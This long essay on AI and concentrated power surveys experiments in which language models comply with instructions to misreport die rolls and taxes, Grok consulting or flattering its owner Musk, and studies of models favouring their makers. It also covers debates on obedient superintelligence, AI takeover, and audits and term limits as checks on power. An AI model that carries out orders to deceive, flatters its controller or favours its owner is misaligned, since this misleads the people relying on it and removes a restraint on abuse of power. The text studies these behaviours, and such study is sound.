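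A superintelligence would be a far more powerful version of the dial. A ruler can also give vague orders to human officials, but someone has to work out what the orders mean and may come back to ask. The controller of a superintelligence could ask it to keep the capital quiet before the anniversary of a massacre and never learn how many people it had detained to do so.

### Orders to cheat

Many people now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, as they would to an employee. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write short instructions for reporting the die rolls, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans.

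The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned more if they followed them. Nearly all the agents obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions called for the maximum lie, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Fewer than half of the human agents complied, despite the extra pay.

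The team repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. This time cheating hurt a charity that most of them supported. People asked machines for slightly more cheating than they asked of humans, intending them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents. When the instructions were to declare nothing, the agents behaved as follows:

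| | Declared everything | Declared some | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine agents | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and machines were equally likely to disobey completely, but many human agents compromised by declaring some of the income and hiding the rest, which the machines almost never did. Human helpers may therefore restrain a ruler more by carrying out bad orders halfway, which is harder to detect and punish, than by openly refusing. Replacing them with machines would remove this restraint, even if the machines refused outright as often as people do.

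The compliance rates are a poor guide to the future, because all four models are old by 2026 standards and developers can change how often a model refuses. Ending each instruction with a sentence that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls greatly reduced cheating. Vaguer reminders about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating. The experiments show only that these models' default behaviour offered little protection, not whether developers should build in rules that an owner cannot remove.

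People also help decide what kind of agent they get. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. But about three-quarters of those who had tried delegating in the die and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Those tasks were short and easy, so this preference may not extend to running a country.

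### Grok and its owner

Two episodes in 2025 involved an AI that deferred to its owner or praised him. In July, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

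xAI's instructions for Grok did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinions mattered. xAI similarly said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's views. xAI then instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

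In November, days after the release of Grok 4.1, the chatbot began to praise Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it called him, among other things, fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. The posts disappeared, and Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to provoke bad answers. Some users were probably trying to get absurd replies, but as Engadget pointed out, many of the questions look straightforward. The rise in Grok 4.1's sycophancy score is suggestive, but that test measured agreement with users, not admiration for Musk, so it can't explain the episode.

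These incidents show that an AI can favour its owner without being explicitly told to. If Musk had asked Grok 4 for its view in July, it might have repeated his own posts to him as a second opinion. But users tend to share the most striking answers, and Grok did not always behave this way. Willison mentions another user who asked the same question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements before answering "Palestine".

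Systematic tests have had more mixed results. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It scored each company's models on how much more favourably they treated stories about their own maker. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that the models always defended their maker and always condemned its rivals. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no detectable favouritism.

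For all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased. Finke and Casper suggest this could be real progress, a coincidence, or a sign that newer models recognise when they are being tested. They could not tell whether the companies intended the bias.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for favouritism by comparing Wikipedia's biographies with those in Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Republican politicians' biographies sounded more conservative in Grokipedia, but the shift was no larger for 27 Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political committee than for 31 in similar races without it. With so few politicians, the comparison could have missed a modest bias. Still, this result and those for the newest models give little reason to think that AI systems in general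 increasingly favour their owners.

### Who decides whether the adviser is honest

The controllers of a superintelligence would have good reason to want the truth from it, since false reports like those Mao received can lead to famine. An honest adviser might also improve its controllers' judgement. The ordinary model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made people's views more moderate, and people in the *Science* experiments were more willing to apologise after a chatbot criticised them. A superintelligence could also explain what a vague order would involve before acting on it. The controllers' situation would then be more like that of the people who wrote a rule for each number on the die, most of whom stayed honest.

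But this only works if the controllers keep choosing honesty. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then pick one to continue with. About 55 per cent picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half picked a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so a controller might well start with an honest adviser. Over decades, though, the controller would often be tired or angry and could then ask for a gentler adviser, and an intent-aligned system would comply.

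Controllers could also demand accurate facts about harvests, rivals and public opinion, but approval for whatever they decided to do about them. Their plans would still work, so the flattery would do them no practical harm. The accuracy might also make the flattery more persuasive. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective, and an adviser that was right about everything else would seem very objective.

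## The 2026 debate on whether secure power would corrupt or improve a ruler

In 2026, Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated how risky it would be if a powerful AI obeyed one or a few people. They disagreed about, among other things, whether a controller would keep choosing an honest adviser. They exchanged drafts in private, and each revised his own to answer the other's. They stopped after about ten rounds over a month, still disagreeing, and published both statements on the internet forum LessWrong.

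Herd and cousin_it would both rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that developers made it value-aligned. They disagreed about what to do if neither happens. Herd thought putting one person in charge of an intent-aligned superintelligence would probably be less dangerous than giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. cousin_it thought spreading AI among many people gave a much better chance of a good future.

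### Why Herd expects a secure ruler to improve

Herd makes his case at greater length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It rests on four premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill. They may care about other things far more, but few have no sympathy at all or enjoy cruelty.
2. Rulers have done most of their harm because they were competing for wealth, afraid of losing power or badly informed.
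3. A loyal superintelligence would remove these causes. The ruler would have no rivals, could get the truth by asking for it, and would be so rich that generosity cost almost nothing.
4. Circumstances shape character, so a ruler in the best possible circumstances would slowly become a better person.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 per cent. He counts an outcome as good if it would please both the people living in it and thoughtful people today. He allows that the ruler might be somewhat vain, and jokes that everyone might have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a thousand years. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, because a sadist or a psychopath might get control and no amount of comfort would improve such a person. These figures are guesses, and Herd says his uncertainty is large.

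He sums up the argument by saying that secure power "probably purifies", meaning that a ruler with time to think would make his beliefs and values more consistent. That would be good if they were mostly good to begin with and terrible if they weren't. This is closer to claiming that power amplifies what is already there than that it improves people.

One of Herd's examples is the last period of serfdom in Russia. He thinks the nobles were selfish but seldom sadistic. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble facing ruin tried to extract more from his estate. Herd says he learned all of this by asking two AI models, so the example is more an illustration than evidence.

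In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet Union's Ryazan region promised Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that he would triple meat production. Officials slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that they crippled production in later years, and the chief killed himself in disgrace. Herd argues that blunders like this, and the famines that followed some of them, have killed perhaps ten times as many people as malice has. But he adds that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. This matters because a superintelligence could warn a ruler about a famine, but the ruler would still have to care enough to stop it.

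### Subjects whom nobody needs

cousin_it starts from the historical pattern that people suffer more as their ruler's power over them grows. His main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians far better than he treated the Congolese. Herd would reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's labour. But that may be no comfort. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, cousin_it points out, and drove them off land that it wanted.

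A ruler might have so much land and wealth that he could easily spare some for his favourite creatures. cousin_it asks why those creatures should be the people already alive. The ruler could design new ones he liked better, or keep some existing people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone might want to impose a religion or an ideology. cousin_it imagines him ordering conversion therapy for gay people, or trying to create a "New Soviet Man".

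Herd's third premise is that generosity would require little sacrifice from a ruler, but so would cruelty. Suppose a ruler cares about a stranger's wellbeing a thousandth as much as his own. If a good home is worth 500 units of wellbeing to her, giving her one is worth 0.5 units to him. A Russian noble who had to give up 5 units of comfort to provide it would refuse, while a ruler who had to give up only 0.01 units because machines built it would agree. Now suppose that humiliating her would lower her wellbeing by 500 units and give him 1 unit of pleasure. He would do that too, because her loss matters only 0.5 units to him. Slight goodwill is enough to make a ruler generous when he gives up almost nothing, but it doesn't stop him from doing harm he enjoys.

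cousin_it made a similar point in an earlier discussion. He had often read that the powerful would surely spare 1 per cent of their wealth for everyone else, and he answered that charity is not the only small urge they have. They also like to lord it over people. Some of the powerless might live in pleasant zones that a kind owner paid for, and others would live in zones with a different owner.

A critic of Herd's essay objected that it amounted to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried". In the critic's view, someone who hurts others for a small profit is a bad person, and taking away the profit doesn't make him a good one. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter when one AI could outproduce everyone else. His reply addresses harm done for money, but not harm done for pleasure, status or a cause.

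cousin_it thinks rulers would refuse to have a wise AI that tried to talk them out of such things. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government in any way. He writes that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and that a ruler whose AI only agreed with him could drift into a world of his own where other people seemed less important or less real.

Herd doubts that this would happen by accident, because an AI clever enough to rule the world would know when it was flattering someone. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and he would remember asking, which doesn't happen in ordinary self-deception. But remembering may not help much, since flattery still worked when Ibrahim and colleagues kept a warning about it on screen throughout a conversation. Herd also concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, stick to bad decisions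 and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits could lead them to order the AI to be sycophantic.

### The four premises and the evidence

Of Herd's premises, the first has the most experimental support. Most of the rich Dutch households posted a stranger's letter, and people who received $10,000 spent nearly two-thirds of it in ways that benefited others. However, most of the Lausanne leaders with the greatest power took money from their followers. If people were as good as Herd believes, cousin_it argues, rich societies would not have so much easily preventable homelessness.

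The second premise is partly right. Poor households did fewer favours the further they were from payday, which suggests that pressure makes people less considerate. But the Lausanne leaders had no rivals and nothing to fear, and they still took the money. The third premise is right about cattle and harvests, since machines could count them. It is doubtful about honest advice, since 55 per cent of people who could choose between chatbots picked the flattering one.

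The fourth has almost no support. Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied for years but showed no sign of becoming better people, and British winners seemed to become less egalitarian. The new supervisors who grew more conscientious had bosses who expected them to. None of these people had secure power, so the findings don't refute Herd either.

### Would a ruler ever stop to reflect?

One commenter on the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because something in their lives has gone wrong, and many first try to distract themselves with entertainment and shopping. A superintelligence would offer much better distractions. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who never faces difficulty or matures unless he asks to. He probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't clear that an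 adult with the same powers would do better.

The same commenter doubted Herd's prediction that most people, after reflection, would believe that everyone should be free and happy, and would still keep plenty of resources for their own projects. Herd finds it hard to imagine a ruler choosing a dull or narrow future and never changing his mind. The commenter compared him to a Christian who can't imagine people living without God and never trying to worship him.

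Herd answered that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. He argued that a ruler who cares about people even slightly more than he wants them to suffer would only have to tell the AI to make their lives better. This may be a stronger argument than the original, because it relies on weaker assumptions. But it gives up the fourth premise, and therefore the claim that secure power improves rulers. It also relies on power not making rulers worse.

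Another commenter pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control culture to keep people admiring him. Herd agreed this was a real concern, though a much milder one than the fear that a rebel will torture your family. He thought it could even help, since the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. The ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him, which Herd thought would not necessarily do much harm in itself. Many people would consider it a great harm, and it would also remove honest criticism that might have led the ruler to reflect.

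A simple model shows why such steps matter. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that the ruler sincerely reconsiders what he is doing, and a chance *q* that he does something that rules this out for good. He might forbid the AI to raise the subject, send away his last honest friend, or have the AI edit his brain so that he no longer feels guilt. In all other years nothing changes. The chance that reflection comes first is

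*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is 2 per cent and *q* is 6 per cent, the chance that reflection comes first is 0.02 / 0.08, or 25 per cent. About half of such rulers would have taken one step or the other within nine years, and nearly all within fifty, so living for centuries would make no difference to their chances. Herd's optimism fits a world in which *q* is close to zero, because even a tiny *p* is then enough, given time. With *p* at 2 per cent, reflection would come first 90 per cent of the time only if *q* were no more than 0.22 per cent, or one fatal step in about 450 years.

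Herd thinks *q* is low because a ruler who bound himself for ever would be giving up his own freedom. He may be right about deliberate vows, but a ruler could also close off reflection while trying to do something else, such as sleep better. The model changes a lot if these steps are reversible. If a ruler who has closed off reflection has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming open to it again, he is certain to reflect eventually, but it takes 350 years on average. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that he will reach good conclusions when he does.

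### How many people could be trusted with it?

In another exchange, a commenter took Herd to mean that between 89 and 98 per cent of humanity could safely control a superintelligence. The commenter put the figure below 25 per cent, estimating that more than half of people either would be corrupted or are already narcissistic, sadistic, psychopathic or spiteful, and that more than half of the rest would cause a catastrophe despite meaning well.

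The commenter put narcissism at about 6 per cent of people, sadism at 4 per cent and psychopathy at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. Allowing for overlap, perhaps 10 per cent have at least one of these traits. The commenter also guessed that the odds of psychopathy and narcissism are about five times as high among people who will run the most advanced AI projects. If that applied to the whole 10 per cent, about 36 per cent of those in charge would have at least one of the traits. Herd believes that fewer than 1 per cent of people wish most others harm, and he agrees that such people are more likely to gain power. Starting from 1 per cent, multiplying the odds by five gives about 5 per cent, which is within his range for a very bad outcome.

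Herd and the commenter disagree mostly about whom to count as dangerous. Herd worries about people who want others to suffer, which many narcissists don't. But the commenter suggested that a ruler who longs to be a hero might create worlds full of wretched people so that he could save them. All of these percentages also depend on the questionnaire's cutoff between a trait and a disorder, and nobody has measured the people who run AI companies for these traits.

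Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, thinks such discussions put too much weight on corruption. He has argued that people's values may fail in unfamiliar situations, much as a machine-learning system fails on data unlike its training data. We learned to judge right and wrong in a world of families, neighbours and ordinary lifespans. A kind ruler deciding whether to copy minds or redesign his own might sincerely follow his moral feelings and still make an appalling choice.

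cousin_it has made a related point using "Crash Space", a story by R. Scott Bakker, whose postscript argues that human thinking relies on shortcuts that work only in surroundings like those that produced them. Someone with an obedient AI could use it to alter himself, then use his altered judgement to alter the AI, and go further astray each time. That would be value change without any greed or cruelty, and vetting would not prevent it.

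### One ruler or many

Herd's case depends as much on the danger of spreading AI widely as on the goodness of rulers. He does not object to wide access to today's open models, and says they might even make the world safer. He worries about AI that can invent new weapons or build a still more powerful AI. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but this sort of AI would be like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb.

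Suppose a million people own such an AI and each has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to attack everyone else. On average, there will be about one attack a year. Even if defences stop 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is about 63 per cent. Herd thinks only total surveillance could prevent this, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to avoid.

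cousin_it replies that defences improve as well. Someone else's AI can cure a virus made in a basement, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's. If better defences cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by a tenth every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would be only about 10 per cent, however long the arrangement lasted. The disagreement is therefore about whether defence will outpace attack, and Herd points out that it would have to do so for every kind of weapon anyone invents. But some of cousin_it's examples rely on a powerful state with a bigger AI, and his argument doesn't explain what would restrain that state.

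The debaters also disagreed about the historical evidence. cousin_it argued that spreading power has usually worked well, and noted that British India had famines that killed millions and independent India did not. This is good evidence for accountability, since Indians gained a government they could vote out, but weaker evidence for giving everyone a potential weapon. A commenter in a related discussion argued instead that overwhelming dominance reduces war, citing the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no equal. Wars between states were rare then, but American dominance did not prevent the Rwandan genocide, and American presidents still had to leave office.

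Herd and cousin_it largely agree that several rival rulers could be worse than one. cousin_it expects the rulers who waste the least on ordinary people to win, while Herd expects rivalry to keep rulers frightened and vicious. He would prefer a small group that shared one AI, provided the AI gave the members no way to gain by fighting each other. If 5 per cent of candidates were malevolent and three were chosen at random to decide by majority, the chance of a malevolent majority would be 0.7 per cent. In practice the chance would be higher, because rulers tend to choose allies like themselves.

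Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* puts the best number of powerholders far higher, at about 10,000 to a million, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Its model covers only how a mix of moral views affects the chance of a nearly ideal future. It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it, and Forethought thinks including these would probably favour spreading power even more widely.

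*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* rejects a view its author once held, that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people can) was for good people to get it first. The author now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power. As a compromise, the paper proposes to let the public know what the latest systems can do and watch those who make the decisions, while keeping the systems themselves away from terrorists.

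### Leaving the decision to an AI

cousin_it has ranked the possible futures. An even distribution of power among people comes first, though he thinks it would take a miracle, and AIs with good morals come second. AI that obeys the powerful is third, just ahead of human extinction. Dai was less sure of this order. A moral AI would have to be good at philosophy, which nobody knows how to ensure, whereas some people have at least made philosophical progress before.

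Another participant in that discussion gave an example of how a moral AI could go wrong. Developers might train a chatbot never to write erotica, and a superintelligence built from it might conclude that human sexuality is immoral and remove it from everyone. An obedient AI would give people a chance to notice and correct the mistake.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that a human who used AI to take over the world might be worse than an AI that did so itself. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to train both out of AI, and current chatbots are more patient and honest than most people. But an AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed, so the behavior of current chatbots is weak evidence of how it would rule. A person who seized power would likewise be unusually ruthless. Davidson compares two kinds of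 usurper, whereas the AI that Herd and cousin_it would both prefer has good values and doesn't need to seize power.

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public over whether to leave decisions to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described a developer at a large AI company who expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule people permanently. He didn't want this, but the only alternative he saw was that everyone might die, which he feared more. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

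Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are shown to be safer than human drivers. The comparison works for tasks with an agreed goal, such as arriving safely, but governments mostly have to choose between goals that people disagree about.

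Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "life-critical" decisions should eventually go to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many others even if they decided worse. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

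Other executives had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea terrible. Amodei complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

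On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

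"Human control" doesn't settle the question that Herd and cousin_it debated, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence is a human in control. Amodei's phrase about democratic processes is more specific, and OpenAI's statement does say that competition helps prevent concentration of power. But a promise to keep AI under human control could also rule out the AI that both debaters prefer, which would refuse a dictator's orders. Refusing to round up protesters is very different from governing a country, but the difference would shrink if machines did nearly all the work of the state. An AI that declined to work for one side in a disputed election would then in effect have chosen the winner.

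## Parking tickets, audits and term limits: checks that have been tested

A promise to keep people in control of AI is worth more if someone can hold those people in check. Researchers have tested checks on smaller kinds of power, and the simplest test involved parking tickets in New York. United Nations diplomats there have immunity from prosecution, which let them ignore tickets until late 2002.

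### Diplomats with immunity

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 of them, worth over $18 million in fines. In October 2002 the US State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. The yearly number of unpaid tickets per diplomat changed as follows:

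| Country | Before penalties | After penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Across all the countries, unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent. The estimated fall is still about 97 per cent when paid tickets are included, so the diplomats had not simply started paying.

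Before the change no diplomat faced a legal penalty, so enforcement can't explain why Nigerian diplomats averaged 59 tickets each a year and Norwegians none. Fisman and Miguel attribute such gaps to norms about what an official may do, which diplomats bring from home. They estimate that diplomats from a country as corrupt as Nigeria would collect about five times as many tickets as diplomats from a country as honest as Norway. The pattern was similar for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats can have been rushing to a meeting. But Kuwait had the worst record despite a better than average corruption score, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets despite a poor score. The simple correlation between corruption at home and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18.

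Once penalties began, they affected the number of tickets far more than a diplomat's home country did, but differences between countries remained. Suppose one country's diplomats collect 50 tickets a year each and another's collect 10. If both numbers fall by 98 per cent, the first group gets 1 ticket each and the second 0.2. The gap shrinks from 40 tickets to less than one, but the first group still breaks the rules five times as often. Fisman and Miguel found roughly this pattern, with the link between corruption and tickets about as strong in proportional terms after 2002 as before. Many diplomats seem to have kept their old attitude to parking rules but stopped acting on it.

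Some attitudes may have shifted during the years of immunity. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the number rose fastest, from a very low level, among those from the least corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel put the average rise at 8.4 per cent a month, although they appear to have measured time on a logarithmic scale, which would make the rise much slower. The rise could be disinhibition, as newcomers learned that nothing happened to people who ignored a ticket. It could also be the start of value change, if law-abiding diplomats came to think that the rules were for other people. When Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself, the difference in how fast tickets rose between honest and corrupt countries was no longer significant, so I wouldn't put much weight on either explanation.

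New York's traffic officers had been ticketing diplomats' cars all along, so the city knew which cars had parked illegally and where. Many diplomats kept parking illegally until they were penalized for it.

### Mayors who can't run again

The threat of being voted out restrains an official only if he wants to stay in office. Brazilian mayors may serve no more than two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can hope for re-election. Few second-term mayors come back later. Of those in office from 2001 to 2004, only 12 per cent won again in 2008.

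Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal auditors' reports to measure how much money mayors misappropriated. First-term mayors, who could seek re-election, took 27 per cent less than second-term mayors, so the hope of re-election prevented only about a quarter of the theft. The average municipality received about $2 million from the federal government, and a second-term mayor stole roughly $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor did. These figures imply that second-term mayors took about 10 per cent of the money and first-term mayors about 7.5 per cent.

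Ferraz and Finan explain the difference with a model in which some mayors are honest and others corrupt, and voters can't tell which is which. A corrupt first-term mayor behaves honestly if

*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

Here *r* is what he could steal now, *μ* is what he expects to steal in a second term, *E* is how much he values holding office, and *δ* is how much a future gain is worth to him compared with a present one. Suppose he expects to steal $200,000 in a second term, values holding office at $50,000, and counts future gains at 80 per cent of their value. He will pass up any theft of $200,000 or less to protect his chance of a second term. If someone offers him $300,000, he will take it and accept defeat.

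In this model, an election changes how a corrupt mayor behaves but not what he wants, and voters reward his better behavior with another term, in which he can steal freely. A good record while answerable to voters is therefore weak evidence of how someone will behave without that check, which matters for anyone hoping to choose the controllers of a superintelligence by looking at their careers.

Other explanations for the 27 per cent are possible, and Ferraz and Finan test several:

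- Second-term mayors have all won re-election, so they may be abler politicians and abler thieves. But the difference remained when the comparison used only first-term mayors who went on to win again.
- Towns that re-elect their mayors may simply tolerate more corruption. But the result held up in towns where the sitting mayor had barely won or barely lost in 2000.
- Mayors may learn to steal as the years pass. But second-term mayors still stole more than first-term mayors with the same amount of political experience.

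Ferraz and Finan concede that they can't fully rule out the last explanation. But first- and second-term mayors differed little where there was a local prosecutor or local media, while the gap was 9 percentage points in towns without local media. They think learning alone would not produce this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence against value change, because a mayor who had grown greedier in office might still steal only in a town without a prosecutor.

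The findings complicate the case for term limits. If holding office slowly changed what Dorn wanted, a term limit would help his city by keeping his time in office short. But it would also give him a last term, when voters could no longer threaten to vote him out.

### Audits by lottery

The threat of an audit still applies to a mayor in his last term. Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities for audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each town, going through the accounts and checking whether the schools and clinics listed in them exist. The comptroller publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors and the police.

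*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Towns that had been audited before had about 8 per cent less corruption, and their officials were 20 per cent more likely to have faced legal action. The lottery picked both groups, so the way towns were chosen doesn't explain these differences.

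The 8 per cent fall is much smaller than the 98 per cent fall in New York, but it also measures something narrower. Towns in the comparison group knew that auditors might come too, so the figure covers only the added effect of having been audited, and the whole programme may have done more. A mayor's chance of being audited during one term was also only 9 to 26 per cent, depending on the state, whereas a diplomat with three unpaid tickets could expect to lose his plates.

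News of an audit also affected neighbouring towns. In towns with local media, each additional audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. In 2010 police arrested the mayor of Satubinha after auditors found that he had diverted money from 23 contracts. According to a local activist's blog, people saw the mayor of a neighbouring town leaving in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest.

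Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' choices to estimate why the audits worked. They attribute 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, and much less to better candidates running or voters removing bad mayors. They estimate that increasing the legal consequences of corruption by a tenth would reduce it by nearly a tenth. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8 per cent reduction.

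Avis and colleagues describe other experiments that raised the risk of an audit directly. In 2009 the Brazilian comptroller warned 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 per cent. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken randomly varied the chance that auditors would inspect village building projects. About 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing, and making an audit certain reduced this by 8 percentage points. So about two-thirds as much money still went missing when officials knew that auditors were coming. Olken's explanation was that the audits seldom found proof of theft and mostly found mismanagement, which is harder to punish.

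### Judging results or judging methods

Voters mostly see results, such as a finished road, while auditors can see that the mayor's cousin won the contract with a forged bid. Psychologists call the first kind of scrutiny accountability for outcomes and the second accountability for process.

An official who is judged only on outcomes can gamble. Suppose a mayor skips the safety inspection of a bridge and keeps the fee, and the chance of a collapse during his term is 2 per cent. Judged on results, he will look competent 98 times out of 100, and better than an honest mayor whose bridge falls in a freak flood. Anyone who checked the process would catch him whether or not the bridge fell. If he expected this check, he would also have to think of a justification before he acted, and he might notice that he had none.

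The Brazilian results fit this up to a point. Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who hoped for re-election committed as many violations that voters could hardly see as mayors who could not run. But checking the process has limits too. The audits that Avis and colleagues studied reduced corruption but not mismanagement, and a careful official can prepare perfect paperwork for a bad purpose. The judge must also understand the decision well enough to find the flaw in it, which is feasible with a bridge contract but would be much harder with a plan that a superintelligence had drawn up.

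### Does being elected make a leader kinder?

Elections might also work in a gentler way, if leaders feel grateful to the people who chose them. Drazen and Ozbay (2019), in *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. In each round, a group of three contained two candidates and one citizen. Everyone received a random number from 0 to 100 as their favourite policy, and a leader then picked the policy for the group. Each person earned

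100 − |favourite policy − chosen policy|

points, with five points worth a dollar. In some sessions the citizen elected the leader, and in others a computer appointed one of the candidates at random. Nobody stood for re-election, and the groups changed every round.

Suppose the leader's favourite number is 60 and the citizen's is 40. If the leader picks 60, she earns 100 points and the citizen 80. If she picks 55, she earns 95 and the citizen 85. Elected leaders chose a number other than their own favourite 39.7 per cent of the time, and appointed leaders 25.3 per cent. When elected leaders did so, they tended to favour the citizen who had voted for them over the losing candidate. This resembles the reciprocity of the Zambian office-holders, which could also benefit bribers.

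The journal that accepted the paper commissioned a replication before publishing it. *A Journal-Based Replication of "Being Chosen to Lead"* (Drazen, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result among another 120 students, at the University of Valencia in Spain, where appointed leaders were significantly less selfish than elected ones.

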